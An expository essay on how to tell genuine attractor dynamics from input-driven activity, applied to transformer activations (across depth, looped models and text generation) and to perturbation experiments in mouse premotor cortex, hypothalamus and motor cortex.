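# Evidence for attractor dynamics in transformer activations

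## What an attractor is, and what could be one in a transformer

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states to which a system returns by its own dynamics. A marble in a bowl has one attractor, at the bottom, and a light switch has two. Neuroscientists have used the idea for more than four decades to explain memory. In this account, a stimulus selects one of several stable patterns in a population of cells, and the cells store that selection by staying in the pattern after the stimulus has gone.

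Researchers who study language models have recently begun to use the vocabulary of attractors. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one). Most language models are transformers, and the numbers a transformer computes to make a prediction are its activations. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), for example, reports "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers of one transformer. This kind of claim is about what the model does by itself. The rival explanation is that activations simply follow the text. On that account, they cluster because there are different kinds of text, and they recover from a disturbance because the text is still in the input.

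### States, rules and fixed points

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables plus all the rules that determine how those variables change. The system's state is the values of its variables at one instant, which can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. When time moves in steps, the update rule is a function, or map, that turns the present state x into the next state x′ (the prime does not mean a derivative here). If a description leaves out a variable that affects the next state, that variable acts as an outside input to the rest.

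An attractor, in Khona and Fiete's definition, is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest example is a stable fixed point, a single state that maps to itself and that nearby states approach, but repeating cycles and chaotic sets can be attractors too. For example, a system with one variable might follow the rule x′ = tanh(2x), where x′ is the next value and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. From 0.1, the next values are 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95, approaching about 0.96. From −0.1, the values are the same with the sign reversed, so they approach −0.96. This rule also has a fixed point at 0, but it isn't an attractor because nearby states move away from it. The basin of attraction of 0.96, meaning the set of starting states that end there, is every positive number.

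The slope of the rule at a fixed point determines whether the point is stable, because each step multiplies a small displacement by roughly that slope. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement roughly doubles at each step. At 0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so each step removes about five-sixths of a small displacement. With many variables, a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian replaces the single slope. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) states that a fixed point is then stable if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues (its stretching factors along particular directions) are smaller than 1 in size.

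With more variables, a fixed point can also attract along some directions and repel along others, which makes it a saddle point. If we add a second variable with the rule y′ = 0.5y, the origin becomes a saddle point. A state that starts at x = 0.01, y = 1 approaches the origin for three steps, moving to (0.02, 0.50), (0.04, 0.25) and (0.08, 0.13). Then the growth in x dominates, and the state moves away toward the attractor at x = 0.96. A state that starts at x = −0.01 with the same y follows almost the same path at first but ends at the opposite attractor. As Farid notes, trajectories slow down near a saddle for a long time and then move on quickly, so a state that has almost stopped changing may not have reached an attractor. Two runs that begin close together and end far apart may have passed a saddle, although nearby states also move apart in many systems without one.

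A contraction is a map, such as y′ = 0.5y, that brings every pair of states closer together by at least some fixed factor per step. It has exactly one fixed point, and every state converges to it. The tanh rule has two resting states, so it cannot be a contraction. Near 0, it doubles small distances instead of shrinking them.

All of this assumes autonomous dynamics, in which changes come from the system's own state rather than from an outside input that varies or favours particular states. No circuit in a living brain fully meets this condition. Khona and Fiete require only "effectively autonomous" dynamics, which allow inputs that are constant and untuned, meaning that they do not push towards some candidate attractor states more than others.

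### Khona and Fiete's criteria

Khona and Fiete derive testable predictions from the definition. The system's states should lie on or near a small set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and should return to that set quickly after a perturbation. The set should also be invariant, meaning that the same states persist over time, across conditions, between waking and sleep, and after the experimenter removes tuned input. Integrators are circuits that add up a signal, such as turning speed, to keep track of a quantity, such as heading. They must also satisfy isometry, meaning that equal changes in the quantity take up equal lengths along the set of attractor states. Isometry doesn't apply to a system that only settles into one of several separate resting states.

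Khona and Fiete call localised states and recovery from perturbation necessary but not sufficient for an attractor, and they give two ways for a circuit without recurrent attractor dynamics to show both. The inputs and the behaviour may themselves have few dimensions, in which case the circuit's localised states reveal little about the circuit. Or the inputs may be rich but reach the circuit through a narrow feedforward projection. For example, if two upstream cells drive a thousand downstream ones, the thousand can only produce patterns from a two-dimensional family. If an experimenter pushes them out of that family, the perturbation fades as soon as the upstream drive sets their firing rates again, even if the downstream cells have no connections among themselves.

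Khona and Fiete therefore call invariance the "essential, defining prediction". If strong connections within the circuit generate and stabilise the states, the states should persist after the input that selected one of them is gone. Some brain circuits have passed tests of this sort. Khona and Fiete also suggest a perturbation to test separately whether the recorded circuit produces the attractor or only reads it out from elsewhere. When a push moves the state from one resting state to another along the set of attractors, the change should outlast the push if the circuit is a source of the dynamics, but not if it is only downstream.

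### Two systems that look alike

A one-variable example shows the problem. We can compare the tanh rule, which is bistable (it has two stable states), with a driven rule, x′ = 0.5x + u, where u is an outside input held at +0.5 on some runs and −0.5 on others. At each step, the driven system loses half of its state and adds the input. With u = +0.5, the loss and input balance at x = 1, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. With u = −0.5, they balance at x = −1.

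In both systems, an observer who records many runs but cannot see u finds two tight clusters, at 1 and −1 in one system and at 0.96 and −0.96 in the other. If the observer pushes the state from the upper cluster down to 0.2, it climbs back within about five steps in both systems. The last two columns show what happens with no push and no input.

| Step | Driven, u = +0.5, pushed to 0.2 | Bistable, pushed to 0.2 | Driven, u now 0 | Bistable, no input |
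|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Removing the input immediately distinguishes the two systems, while clusters and recovery do not. When u is 0, the driven system has only the trivial state of no activity, but the bistable system keeps both of its states because it has positive feedback. When x is near zero, the rule doubles it, which outweighs decay, so x grows until the tanh curve flattens. Khona and Fiete identify strong recurrent positive feedback as the general principle behind attractor states in neural circuits, except for the trivial state.

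The driven system's state at 1 is an attractor for as long as u stays at +0.5, because a constant input can count as part of the rule. Each input gives a different rule, so 1 and −1 are attractors of two different systems, each a contraction with a single resting state. The bistable system, by contrast, has two resting states under one rule.

A harder push also distinguishes the two systems, though less reliably. If the state is moved from the upper cluster to −0.2, the driven system, with u still at +0.5, returns through 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85, while the bistable one moves to −0.96 and stays there. But tuned input can hide bistability. Changing the tanh rule to x′ = tanh(2x + 0.6) removes the lower state, so the system returns to the upper state after every push. An experimenter who leaves a strong tuned input on can therefore mistake either system for the other.

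### What there is to measure inside a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions. It compares a "query" vector from each position with "key" vectors from that position and all earlier ones, then averages the "value" vectors from those positions, weighted by how well the query and key match. A small feedforward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately, though some models run attention and the MLP in parallel. After the final layer, the model computes its prediction for the next token from the vector at the last position.

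While it generates text, a model stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for standard full attention, the cache holds nothing that the residual stream does not already determine, because keys and values are fixed functions of the residual vectors. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generation produced the same tokens with and without the cache when the models always chose the most likely token. The residual vectors at all positions of any one layer fully determine the output.

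Researchers disturb these activations in two main ways. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with a chosen one, or with one recorded from another run, and observe the effect. In steering, they add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations to change the model's behaviour. In the terms of the driven system, a steering vector that stays on throughout a run is a tuned input u. The model's behaviour after the experimenter switches u off could be evidence of an attractor, but a change in behaviour while u is on is not.

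When nobody intervenes, the hidden state at each position in a standard decoder (a transformer that reads from left to right) depends only on the tokens up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out. The same prefix gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on the hardware. A model can show hysteresis, the dependence of a present state on past input, only through tokens that are still in its context. Clusters among the activations of an undisturbed model are therefore always, in one sense, clusters of texts.

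*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports a theoretical result that the map is also one-to-one, so different prompts give different hidden states. This leaves open whether transformers have attractors, because attraction means that the distance between states shrinks, and it can shrink without reaching zero. The tanh rule is also one-to-one, and two different starting points still differ after any finite number of steps, even if only in the tenth decimal place.

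An attractor claim also needs a time axis, and a transformer offers three.

### Depth

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls a single token's path through the layers "vertical" and a path along the generated tokens at one layer "horizontal". On the vertical axis, the full state is the set of residual vectors at all positions. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) insist on this in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, because attention couples the positions. Many experiments record much less. Fernando and Guitchounts followed only the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and residual vectors of 4,096 numbers. For a text of 100 tokens, that is 4,096 numbers out of a state of 409,600. The last position is still a sensible choice, because it is the only one with access to the whole text.

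What counts as input depends on whether the state includes all positions or only the last one. If it includes all positions, the text enters once, as the starting point, and there is no outside input afterwards. If it includes only the last position, every attention layer adds new input from the other positions, and that input is tuned to the particular text. Displacing the last position in layer 10 leaves the earlier positions unchanged, and attention from layer 11 onward can still bring in information from them. If the last position then returns to its original course, this input may be the cause.

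A further difficulty is that the update rule changes from layer to layer. Farid writes each step as x′ = x + f(x), where f depends on the layer's own weights. The dynamics are therefore non-autonomous even when the state includes every position, and a fixed point of layer 10 need not be a fixed point of layer 11. The process also ends after between 6 and about 100 steps, whereas an attractor is defined by where states go in the long run. Farid concludes that concepts such as attractor must be replaced by finite-time versions. Fernando and Guitchounts concede that transformers lack the inherent dynamics in time that recurrent networks have.

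Nishikawa and colleagues redefine a basin as the set of sequence states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers. They say explicitly that this is not a basin of attraction in the strict sense. Their version is measurable and useful for studying when an answer has become settled, but it does not require attraction. Any network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs divides its inputs into two such regions, whether or not the states inside a region move closer together.

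The idealised theory uses one map for all layers, so it may not describe real models well. Mathematicians have proved for simplified versions of attention that the token vectors drift together as depth grows. Farid tested this in GPT-2, an early language model with twelve layers, using a score that reaches 1 when all token vectors point the same way. With random weights, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The trained vectors were closely aligned in the last layer because they had been aligned from the start, so measuring only the last layer would have wrongly suggested that they converged. *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) also cites numerical evidence that weights that vary with depth, as learned weights do, may prevent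 the clustering.

### Loops

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its update rule stays the same from one loop to the next. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into an embedding e. A core block of four layers, R, then repeatedly updates a latent state s by the rule s′ = R(e, s), starting from random numbers, and two final layers turn the last s into a prediction. Training used 32 loops on average, but the model can run more loops in use. The state of this system is s at all token positions, and the input is e, which enters at every loop.

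The text, as e, therefore enters the loop at every step. Geiping and colleagues justify this by comparing the loop to an algorithm that fits a curve to data, which must use the data at each step. They argue that if e entered only at the start, the outcome would depend only on the starting conditions. They aim for path independence, meaning that the loop reaches the same final state from any random start. They also tried giving the core block the number of the current step, which in effect makes its rule change over time, and found that this interfered with path independence and left models unable to benefit from extra loops.

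This is very close to the driven system. *Parcae* (2026) writes the update of looped models as a multiple of the old state, plus a multiple of the injected input, plus a nonlinear term in both. Without the nonlinear term, and with the multiples set to 0.5 and 1, the update is x′ = 0.5x + u. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that attraction alone is trivial to obtain, since any contraction has it, and that a useful looped model must have fixed points that vary with the input. A looped model that works as intended may therefore have a different fixed point for each text, as the driven system has for each u. To establish bistability, an experimenter would have to hold e constant and show that different starting states end in different places, which cannot happen in a path-independent model.

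### Generated tokens

The remaining candidate is text generation, in which the model emits a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The weights stay the same throughout, so here too the rule is constant, and there is no built-in limit of a hundred steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats the process as a control system whose state is the entire token sequence. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) instead uses the key-value cache as the state and treats the sampled token as an action on it, so the transition is deterministic once the token is sampled.

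In either description the state grows with each token, so it can never return to an earlier value. Even a model that repeats one word forever is not at a fixed point, because its context gets one token longer at every step. Farid deals with this by reading all statements about loops and attractors in generation as statements about a projection of the state, the last stretch of tokens. Jaca and colleagues make a similar reduction when they follow the hidden state of the newest token. This is reasonable, but it makes the older tokens an input again, since they affect what comes next and lie outside the part being observed.

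The boundary between state and input is also harder to draw here than on the other two axes. In the scheme of Bhargava and colleagues, each new token comes either from outside (a user, say) or from the model. Tokens from outside are input, while the model's own tokens are input to the next forward pass but internal to the system as a whole. Sampling also adds random noise, unless the model always picks the most likely token.

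The prompt stays in the context while the model writes, and every later token can attend to it, so a prompt that sets a topic or mood is a tuned input that stays on. If the model keeps to that mood for ten thousand tokens, it may be behaving like the tanh rule or like x′ = 0.5x + u with u still at +0.5. Deleting the prompt halfway through partly sets u to zero, but the text the model wrote under its influence remains in the context. Whether that text counts as the system's own state or as a copy of the input depends on how much of the prompt one could reconstruct from it.

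## Two brain circuits tested by perturbation

Neuroscientists have pushed activity away from a proposed attractor in two regions of the mouse brain and recorded where it went. One region is the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor area active while a mouse prepares to lick. Activity there seems to settle into one of two states, one for each lick direction. The other is a small part of the hypothalamus, which controls innate behaviour such as fighting and mating. Its proposed attractor is a continuous line of states, which would let the circuit hold any level of aggression or arousal within a range.

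### Two endpoints in ALM

Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and their collaborators published the ALM experiments in 2019. *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (Simons Foundation, 2019) describes the task. A sound indicated whether the mouse should lick left or right, and the mouse had to remember its choice during a short delay before licking. Neurons in ALM stayed active during the delay. This activity needs an explanation because an input to a single cell generally affects its output for only about 20 milliseconds. If the effect decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds (falling to about 37% of its starting size in that time), less than 1% remains after 100 milliseconds.

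The researchers injected current into individual cells while recording their voltage, and found that the cells neither became slower nor started to fire in extended bursts during the delay. The activity therefore had to come from connections among cells or from continuing input.

A network could hold the choice in at least two ways. An integrator can rest at any level on a continuum, so small random disturbances accumulate, and trials that began with the same sound should drift apart during the delay. In a network with two discrete attractors, activity settles into one of them, like a ball rolling into one of two valleys, so trials with the same sound should draw together. Trials in ALM drew together, which is evidence against the integrator. But they would also draw together if a steady input from another region pushed activity towards "left" on left trials and "right" on right trials.

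The researchers then briefly silenced ALM with light during the delay, a method called photoinhibition. In a common version, the light excites inhibitory cells, which silence the excitatory cells around them. After the light went off, activity usually returned to the endpoint it had been approaching. Occasionally it went to the other endpoint, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction.

| Explanation | Spread across trials during the delay | After a brief push |
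|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Grows | Activity stays where the push left it |
| Two discrete attractors | Shrinks | Activity returns, or switches if the push was large enough |
| Outside input that differs between left and right trials | Shrinks | Activity returns to the original side |
| Observed in ALM | Shrank | Activity usually returned and sometimes switched |

If an undisturbed outside source were still signalling "left", activity should have returned to the left endpoint from wherever the light had pushed it, as in the driven rule x′ = 0.5x + u. On the trials where activity switched, the brief disturbance instead had a lasting effect, and the final state matched what the animal did. Inagaki and colleagues also built a network model with two attractors that accounted for much of the data.

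Activity in ALM can also ramp up as the lick approaches, and an outside input could cause this. If that input is the same on left and right trials, it cannot explain which endpoint the activity reaches. But it would change the rule during the delay, so the endpoints may move while the activity approaches them.

### The wider loop around ALM

The argument from switched trials assumes that silencing ALM did not disturb the outside source. But ALM sends signals to other regions that send signals back, so silencing it could also have changed the input it receives. In that case, the two states would belong to a larger circuit that includes ALM.

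ALM depends on other regions, including the thalamus and the cerebellum. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) reports that the thalamus, a relay structure, excites ALM more strongly than other cortical areas do. Silencing the connected part of the thalamus reduced ALM activity in every layer of the cortex, most in the deep layers. Silencing the sensory cortex or the ALM of the other hemisphere quietened most neurons near the surface but affected the deep layers less. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* (2019), researchers activated the cells that inhibit the cerebellum's output while mice ran towards a reward. ALM activity began to fall about 10 milliseconds later. In one group of 49 ALM neurons, the average firing rate dropped from 19.2 to 14.6 spikes per second before the mice changed speed.

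These results don't show that the thalamus or cerebellum stores the choice, because a region can supply excitation that ALM needs for both of its states without favouring either. For example, if a loss of background excitation reduced the 2 in the bistable rule x′ = tanh(2x) to 0.8, both stable states would disappear, leaving only the state at 0. Removing that excitation would erase the memory even though the excitation carried no information about left or right.

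The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure with connections to and from ALM, is a better candidate for helping to store the choice. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* (2023) explains how a brief disturbance can locate a memory within a network of regions. If several regions each maintain the choice independently, a disturbance to one should soon fade because the others restore its activity. If one region determines the choice for the rest, a brief disturbance there should have a lasting effect everywhere. Silencing the colliculus on one side early in the delay could persistently bias the choice activity in ALM. But earlier work had shown that changing activity in ALM can also bias the choice. Each region can therefore shift the shared state, as expected if the two form a loop.

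Experiments on timing show that fast recovery in one brain region can be misleading. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) reports recordings from 255 ALM neurons in six mice while the researchers inhibited a class of cells in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. The ALM activity that normally ramps up towards the lick stopped progressing and moved back slightly along its usual path. About as many ALM neurons became significantly more active (18.0%) as less active (16.7%), so the striatum was not simply supplying ALM with excitation. When the inhibition ended, the ramp resumed almost parallel to the ramp on undisturbed trials and did not quickly catch up with it.

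By contrast, after the researchers silenced ALM itself, the timing signal returned to its earlier level significantly faster. In their network model, ALM recovers quickly because it follows an integrator below the cortex, which kept time while ALM was silenced. An experimenter who recorded only from ALM could have taken this recovery as a sign of an attractor there.

The left-right choice may work differently from timing, and the switched trials are still strong evidence that some circuit including ALM has two stable states. Silencing one region and watching it recover, as in the photoinhibition experiments, cannot show how much of that circuit lies in ALM. A direct test would hold the rest of the loop at the same fixed level for left and right and check whether ALM still has both states.

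### A line fitted to recordings

A line attractor is a continuous row of resting states that attracts activity from either side. In a system that updates by the rules x′ = x and y′ = 0.5y, the line attractor is y = 0, and every state on it stays where it is. The effect of a push in y halves at each step, returning the state to the line, while the effect of a push in x lasts indefinitely. Successive pushes in x therefore add up, so a line attractor can act as an integrator.

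*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of a line attractor in the VMHvl, a subdivision of the hypothalamus. Activating certain neurons there makes male mice attack, and silencing them blocks natural aggression. But few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks, so the researchers looked for a pattern across the population. They used recordings from six male mice meeting other mice. Miniature head-mounted microscopes tracked the activity of individual neurons by detecting calcium signals.

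The researchers fitted a model that compresses the activity into seven or eight variables and describes how they change with three or four linear rules, each applying in a different part of the state space. Each rule has the form x′ = Ax + b, where x is now a list of variables and A is a matrix. An eigenvalue of A with size λ gives a time constant of 1/|log λ| steps. For λ = 0.5 that is 1.4 steps, and for λ = 0.999 it is about 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten samples per second. Under the rule that applied during most attacks, one dimension had a time constant of over 100 seconds, much longer than that of any other dimension.

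Activity along this slow dimension rose as encounters escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed, 0.66 while they mounted the other male to show dominance, and 0.82 while they attacked. It stayed high between bouts, so it did not simply reflect the movements. Across 14 animals, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77; a straight-line fit accounts for 77% of the variance).

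A slow variable in a fitted model may reflect a slow input, and models of this kind can show attractors that the circuit doesn't have. Nair and colleagues had some evidence against both possibilities. The time constants were similar whether or not they gave the model the distance and facing angle between the mice, which they used as stand-ins for sensory input. A neighbouring region, the medial preoptic area, showed no comparable slow dimension during fights, so the method doesn't always find one.

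In some sessions, the experimenters removed the first intruder and introduced a second 30 to 60 seconds later. The second mouse's arrival pushed neural activity off the line, and the activity then returned to almost the same point. But a new mouse is also a sensory input, and the first mouse's scent could have lingered. Nair and colleagues stated that only direct perturbation of neurons could show whether the attractor was autonomous or input-driven, and whether the dynamics arose in this region or elsewhere.

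### Pushes along the line and across it

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried out that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Their method requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting, so they let it watch other mice fight instead. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor during fighting also contributed during watching.

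The researchers recorded neurons in each head-fixed mouse while it watched other mice. Within 15 to 20 minutes, they fitted a two-variable model and used it to choose two sets of five neurons. One set contributed strongly to the slow dimension, which runs along the proposed line, and the other to a faster, nearly perpendicular dimension. The researchers then removed the other mice and, with the head-fixed mouse in complete darkness, activated either set by aiming light at the individual cells. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

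With a time constant of 100 seconds, about 82% of a pulse's effect remains after 20 seconds, so equal pulses 20 seconds apart should produce successive peaks of about 1, 1.8 and 2.5. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2% remains, so every peak should be close to 1.

Pulses to the slow-dimension neurons added up. In eight mice, activity along the line peaked higher with each pulse up to the third, and decayed slowly between pulses without returning to its starting level. Vinograd and colleagues take the lack of growth after the third pulse as a sign that the line has a limited length. In seven mice, pulses to the fast-dimension neurons pushed activity off the line, and it fell back near its starting point before the next pulse. Activating random neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move activity along either one.

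The researchers also combined the two kinds of push, first moving activity up the line and then pushing it sideways. The activity returned to its new position on the line, as it should in a line attractor. A circuit with one quickly restored resting state would have returned to the original baseline instead.

A leftover sensory signal is a poor explanation for these results, because the other mice had gone and the signal would have had to rise after each pulse to one set of neurons but not after pulses to the other. To test whether the targeted cells were individually slow to recover from stimulation, Vinograd and colleagues excluded them, and all cells within 50 micrometres of them, from the analysis. The remaining slow-dimension neurons still showed the accumulating response, so the activity had spread through a network.

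When the researchers activated single slow-dimension neurons, other slow-dimension neurons responded, but fast-dimension neurons hardly did. About 36% of slow-to-slow pairs showed a stronger effect than any slow-to-fast pair. Across eight mice, stronger coupling among slow-dimension neurons correlated with slower decay along the line after the fight (r² = 0.87 with coupling measured after the third pulse), but not with how fast activity rose during the fight (r² = 0.01). The researchers suggest that outside input may drive the rise, in which case the circuit's connections would account for the persistence. If so, a single recording contains an input-driven phase followed by a self-sustained one, and only the second is evidence for an attractor.

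The lasting shifts pass Khona and Fiete's test for a source of the dynamics, so VMHvl neurons probably help to generate the line attractor. The experiments do not show that the VMHvl could generate it alone, because a neuron that responds to the activation of another may receive the signal through a third, and some of these indirect paths may leave the region and come back. Recording or silencing the connected regions during the pulses would test this possibility. The stimulation caused no visible change in the mice's behaviour, so the experiment supports the line attractor but does not show that movement along it makes a mouse more aggressive.

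### The parallel test in females

In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the same region that control sexual receptivity in female mice. Models fitted to 15 females during mating had a slow dimension with an average time constant of 110.7 seconds, compared with 24.5 seconds for the next slowest. Activity along the slow dimension rose through successive bouts of mating and peaked just before the male ejaculated.

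In three of the females, the researchers inhibited VMHvl neurons with light for 10 seconds at a time during mating. Activity left the line, then returned to the nearest point on it after the light went off. They repeated this from different positions along the line. They fitted the model without the data from each inhibition and the 20 seconds after it, and it still predicted the path of the return.

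This is weaker evidence than the experiment in males. The inhibition affected the whole network rather than a chosen set of neurons, and the experiment included no corresponding push along the line to test whether the shift would last. More importantly, the male was still present, and if his behaviour was setting the level of activity, it would have restored that level when the light went off.

A separate experiment addressed part of this problem. After a pair had completed several successful bouts of mating, the researchers remotely activated neurons in the male that put him in a defensive state. He stopped approaching the female for one to five minutes, compared with an average of 13.7 seconds for natural pauses between bouts. In four females, activity along the slow dimension stayed high for minutes during these interruptions, so it did not need continuous contact.

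However, the male's smell and presence remained and may have contributed. When the experimenters confined the male in a perforated cup, the persistence of single neurons, measured by how long a neuron's activity stays correlated with itself, fell from about 19.6 to 14.3 seconds. Since his smell could still reach the female, Liu and colleagues concluded that lingering odour could not fully explain the longer persistence during free mating. Removing the male and then repeating the inhibition would be a cleaner test.

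The line also appeared and disappeared with the female's hormonal cycle. The researchers scored how clearly a line stood out by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, so a dimension four times as slow as the next scores 2. In four females, the average score was 1.9 on receptive days and 0.05 on unreceptive days. On unreceptive days, activity briefly left a single resting point when the male sniffed or mounted, then returned to it. Removing the ovaries also eliminated the line, and hormone treatment restored it.

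This result is compatible with a line attractor that exists only under some hormonal conditions, because a change in hormones can alter how cells respond to each other and so change the rule that governs their activity. Khona and Fiete require the same states to persist across conditions, but persistence across days can't serve as evidence for this attractor. The male also mounted on unreceptive days, so male contact alone does not produce the slow dynamics.

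### Exact lines and slow approximations

A theoretical objection to any claim about a line attractor is that an exact line of resting states does not survive small changes to a circuit. Movement along the line must be exactly zero everywhere, and almost any change to the connections upsets this balance. The connections in a living brain change all the time. Two separate attractors do survive small changes. For example, if the 2 in x′ = tanh(2x) becomes 2.02, the resting states move by only about 0.002.

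Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other. If w is the strength of the inhibition, the rates of change are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − w·x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − w·x₁]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. When w is exactly 1, every non-negative state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is at rest, and together these states form a line.

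A 1% change in w in either direction eliminates the line attractor. If w drops to 0.99, only one stable state remains, in the middle, where both units are at about 0.50. If w rises to 1.01, the middle becomes a saddle point, and there are two stable states, one at each end.

In both cases, however, motion along the old line is slow. At w = 0.99, a displacement along the line decays with a time constant of 100 time units, compared with about half a unit for a displacement across it. Over ten units, the system still works as a memory for a continuous quantity, and an observer who watched for only that long would have difficulty telling the three versions apart.

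Ságodi and colleagues show that this is general, using a theorem about systems that move quickly towards a surface and slowly along it. If a continuous attractor is bounded and pulls in nearby states strongly enough, a small enough change to a sufficiently smooth rule leaves a surface of the same shape close to the old one. This surface still attracts nearby states, and the drift along it is slow. The average error in a stored value after time t is at most t multiplied by the highest drift speed. In the two-unit example, that speed is about 0.007 per time unit, so after ten time units the average error is at most 0.07, or 5% of the line's length. They also prove a converse, that a system with a slow attracting surface of this kind is a small change away from one with an exact continuous attractor.

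The reply works well when the drift is much slower than the behaviour. Ságodi and colleagues give the example of a memory that must last a few tens of seconds in a system that drifts over 1,000 seconds or more. The margin is smaller for the hypothalamic line. With a time constant of 100 seconds, a displacement along it shrinks by 45% in a minute, which is why Nair and colleagues call it a "leaky" approximation. Left alone for long enough, such a circuit would return to baseline, so on the strict definition the baseline may be its only attractor. The experiments show a line that holds its state for tens of seconds to minutes, and the claim should state that time limit.

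The circuit would still need a way to keep activity along even this approximate line from decaying quickly or growing without limit when its connections change. Vinograd and colleagues' simulations suggest that slow chemical signalling between neurons may help. In their model of a purely excitatory network, the network's time constant is τ/|1 − λ|, where τ is the connections' time constant and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix. The table shows two ways to get a network time constant of 100 seconds, and how each time constant changes when every connection is made 1% weaker or stronger.

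| Time constant of connections | λ | Network time constant | Connections 1% weaker | Connections 1% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.999 | 100 seconds | 9 seconds | Activity grows without limit |
| 20 seconds | 0.8 | 100 seconds | 96 seconds | 104 seconds |

Only networks with slow connections, acting over around 20 seconds, matched the measured persistence. The excitatory networks needed sparser connections than the data indicated, but adding fast inhibition let the simulations match the measured 36% as well. Vinograd and colleagues also cite separate experiments in which the line depended on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin, two signalling molecules that could act this slowly.

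If this is right, feedback between neurons extends the memory from 20 seconds to 100, and slow chemistry inside the circuit accounts for the rest of its duration. The dynamics can still be autonomous if the state includes the chemical variables as well as the neurons' firing.

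## Brain activity that looks like an attractor for other reasons

Brain activity can persist, cluster or recover as if an attractor held it in place, even when the recorded circuit has none. Another region may be driving the activity, or a signal may be passing through a long chain of cells. A model that fits the recordings almost perfectly can still contain an attractor that the circuit lacks.

### Motor cortex during a reach

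Many neuroscientists have described motor cortex as a circuit that generates a movement by itself once preparation has put it in the right starting state. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* recounts the main evidence. In 2012, researchers recorded from monkeys reaching for targets and fitted a model that predicted the cells' future activity from their past activity alone. The model accounted for much of the activity, which rotated through the state space. *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* (2024) draws the usual inference that there is no prior reason to suspect that the movement phase needs input.

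Activity can also be predictable from its own past because the input is predictable. Suppose a state follows the rule x′ = 0.5x + u, where the input u alternates between +1 and −1. The state soon alternates between about 0.67 and −0.67, so an observer who cannot see u will fit the rule x′ = −x. That rule describes an oscillation that sustains itself, whereas the real system would lose half its activity at every step without the input.

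Interrupting the input separates the two possibilities. Sauerbrei, Guo and colleagues did this in mice that had learned to reach for food, grab it and eat it (*Motor cortex is an input-driven dynamical system controlling dexterous movement*, posted in 2018 and published in revised form in 2020). They used light to hold the cortex in an abnormal state, then released it. On some trials the cortex went straight into the pattern that controls reaching, without passing through its normal starting state. On others it failed to produce the pattern.

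Although the successful trials look like recovery to an attractor, Sauerbrei and colleagues concluded that outside input probably made the difference between success and failure. The light had put the cortex in much the same state each time, and under an autonomous rule the same state would lead to the same future, apart from noise.

Disturbing the thalamus at the start of a trial prevented the reach, and disturbing it at any later stage stopped the paw from getting closer to the food. If the cortex had needed input only to set its starting state, a reach already under way should have continued.

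This result has a weakness because silencing the thalamus makes cortical activity collapse rapidly and completely (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*), which would stop an autonomous generator too. Losing background excitation likewise removes both resting states of the tanh rule. Li and colleagues also found that cells usually fire above their normal rate just after photoinhibition ends, and more so after brighter light, so activity in those first moments is a poor guide to how a circuit recovers by itself.

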